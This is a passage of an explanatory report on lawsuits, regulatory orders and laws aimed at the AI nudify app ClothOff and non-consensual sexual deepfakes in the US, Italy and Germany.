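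San Francisco did not know who ran ClothOff when it sued, but it had identified an alleged owner by 10 March 2025. The City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) names Sol Ecom, Inc., a Florida company whose address is an apartment in Los Angeles, as the owner of ClothOff and five related sites. The city alleged this "on information and belief", meaning it believed the claim but did not know it first-hand. It stated without that qualification that Sol Ecom owned DrawNudes. Bellingcat had already found ClothOff and DrawNudes using the same Coinbase account, which makes the allegation about ClothOff plausible.

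The city accused several other defendants of producing nude images of both children and adults, but accused Sol Ecom only of producing images of adults. Its lawyers did not explain the difference. ClothOff may have rejected photos of minors, or the lawyers may not have tested it with any. The difference is slight evidence that ClothOff had some kind of filter by then. The Spanish judgment is much stronger evidence that the service produced nude images of children in 2023.

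All of Sol Ecom's sites appeared to be offline by March 2025, but the city warned that the company would probably reopen them or start others. ClothOff was running again by that autumn. On 2 June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that ten major nudify sites were offline or unreachable from California. Some domain registrars, which manage web addresses, had helped. One defendant, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. Der Spiegel published its story based on the whistleblower's information later that month, so the story can't have caused these shutdowns.

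By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and settled with two, and the number of closed sites had risen to 11. Chiu told Mantzarlis that he expected default judgments against at least three more defendants, including Itai Tech, the British company named on some older ClothOff sites. A court can give a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond. Chiu did not mention Sol Ecom in this summary, and there is no public report of a judgment against it.

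A default judgment could help the city even if nobody pays the penalty. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that the city could use one to get orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Such orders could close a site without its owners coming to court. ClothOff has changed addresses and payment routes before, so the city might have to keep finding the new ones.

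In July 2026, Chiu's office also sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against 'nudify' apps*). The letters would have little direct effect on ClothOff, which both stores had already removed by January.

### The Italian order

Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry into ClothOff on 6 August 2025 by sending a request for information to its operator, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., according to the *Italy* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. A New Jersey plaintiff sued the company, which is based in the British Virgin Islands, two months later. The inquiry began within two months of Der Spiegel's German article, but no available account credits the magazine with prompting it.

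On 1 October the authority declared the company's processing of personal data unlawful and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) lists three violations of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The company had no effective way to keep minors from using the service or to stop anyone from uploading pictures of children. It lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people in the photos, including biometric data. It also marked its pictures with the word "Fake", but the mark was barely visible and easy to remove.

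The last finding makes it harder for a nudify app's operators to argue that nobody could mistake its pictures for real ones. An invisible label does little to help a girl whose classmates are passing around a fake picture of her.

Spain's data protection agency had used the same EU regulation to fine one of the boys in Almendralejo. The Italian authority used it against the company that sold the tool, without having to prove that a particular customer had committed a crime. Its order leaves a large gap because it covers only users in Italy, so someone elsewhere could still upload a photo of an Italian.

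In its July 2026 annual report, the authority still described the measure as a provisional limitation (Garante Privacy, 2026). It issued €37 million in fines during 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), but there is no sign that any of them were for ClothOff. Collecting a fine from a company in the British Virgin Islands would be difficult anyway.

### The New Jersey lawsuit

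In October 2025 a 17-year-old girl and her parents sued ClothOff's alleged operators in federal court in New Jersey. She was 14 when she was victimized in the Westfield case. Her lawyers are Shane Vogt, a Florida trial lawyer, and a team from a media freedom clinic at Yale Law School led by John Langford.

She had first sued over a classmate's conduct, hoping to find out what had happened and which pictures he had used. Vogt told Indicator that it became extremely hard to get information from anyone because some of the claims were under federal child pornography law. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows people who might face prosecution to refuse to answer questions.

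The second case is against the company and the two people in Minsk whom The Guardian had linked to the app. The plaintiffs argue that the operators released ClothOff without the safeguards needed to prevent sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025). Vogt thinks existing law is enough to win, including product liability law, which can make a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product. The plaintiffs want the court to close the service and have its images deleted.

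India Weekly reported that they also named Telegram as a nominal defendant because it hosted bots that gave access to ClothOff. A plaintiff usually adds a nominal defendant so that a court order can bind it, without necessarily accusing it of wrongdoing. This may prove practical, since Telegram is much easier to find than ClothOff's owners.

Finding the owners was still a problem in January 2026. In TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn*, Langford said his team believed a brother and sister in Belarus ran the app, possibly as part of a larger international network. The plaintiffs must serve the defendants with the lawsuit before the case can proceed normally, and even a victory would be hard to enforce in Belarus. There appears to have been no judgment by early December 2026.

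If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could demand internal records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Those records might show whether other nudify apps use ClothOff's generator, as the plaintiffs allege, and would be a good way to check what the whistleblower told Der Spiegel about acquisitions. Defendants who don't take part in the case would hand over nothing, but hosting and payment companies in the United States might have useful records.

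ClothOff repeated its claim about minors to Fox News. It also claimed to block images of people who hadn't consented, which is hard to believe because it never asks the people pictured for consent.

San Francisco and the New Jersey plaintiffs name different companies. Sol Ecom may have run the earlier websites and the British Virgin Islands company the later ones, or one or both may be shell companies. The Italian authority names the same company as the New Jersey plaintiffs, but it could have taken the name from ClothOff's own website, where earlier names proved unreliable.

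### Platform bans and criminal cases

Technology companies have done more than the courts to restrict ClothOff. X, Discord, Google and YouTube have banned the app, according to New Jersey 101.5. San Francisco's lawyers had found that customers could sign in with Google, Discord, X or Apple accounts, which made the service easier to use. But in January 2026 anyone could still reach it on the web or through a Telegram bot.

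There is no public report of an arrest or criminal charge against anyone for running ClothOff.

### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025, the United States passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images online, or threaten to, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years for images of adults and three years for images of minors, so New Jersey 101.5's report that offenders face three years is correct only for images of minors. When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it.

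Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to offer a way to report these images. When the person shown makes a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

The law does not make it a crime to build or sell a nudify app, or to create an image and keep it. ClothOff normally sends the picture back to the customer, and a prosecutor would have to stretch the word "publish" to cover that. The celebrity campaign in ClothOff's marketing plan would be a much clearer case, because the company's staff or contractors would be posting the fakes themselves.

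The platform rules also apply to websites that regularly "make available" non-consensual intimate images as part of their business, which could describe a nudify app such as ClothOff. Even if the rules do apply, ClothOff would only have to delete a picture after the victim complained, and most victims don't know that a picture exists until someone else has it.

Some other American laws go further. Since 2025, New Jersey has banned making AI-generated sexual images without consent, as well as distributing them. Minnesota has a law against the tools themselves. In *nudification*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody criticise the Minnesota law as too broad, partly because it applies even if the person pictured consented. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and in September 2026 a judge ruled against the company, partly because it had waited almost three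 months to sue. A ruling on those grounds leaves open whether the law violates free speech.

### German law

Germany had no specific offence for sexual deepfakes in 2025, when Der Spiegel reported that ClothOff planned to spend €150,000 on advertising there. Someone who spread a fake nude could be prosecuted under older laws, such as the ban on publishing a person's portrait without consent, which carries up to a year in prison. Realistic sexual images of children were already illegal. But making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it private was generally not a crime, so ClothOff could have advertised that use to German men without encouraging them to break criminal law.

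In July 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, proposed a new offence of violating someone's personality rights with a digital forgery. The maximum penalty would be two years in prison, or five in serious cases. The proposal was aimed at people who share a forgery, so it would not have covered the man who kept the picture.

The debate became more urgent in January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The federal justice ministry then promised measures against harmful image manipulation. An EU directive already requires Germany and other member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then releasing them to the public without consent, at least where this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the Take It Down Act, the directive mainly concerns publication, so a country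 could comply without banning the sale of nudify apps.
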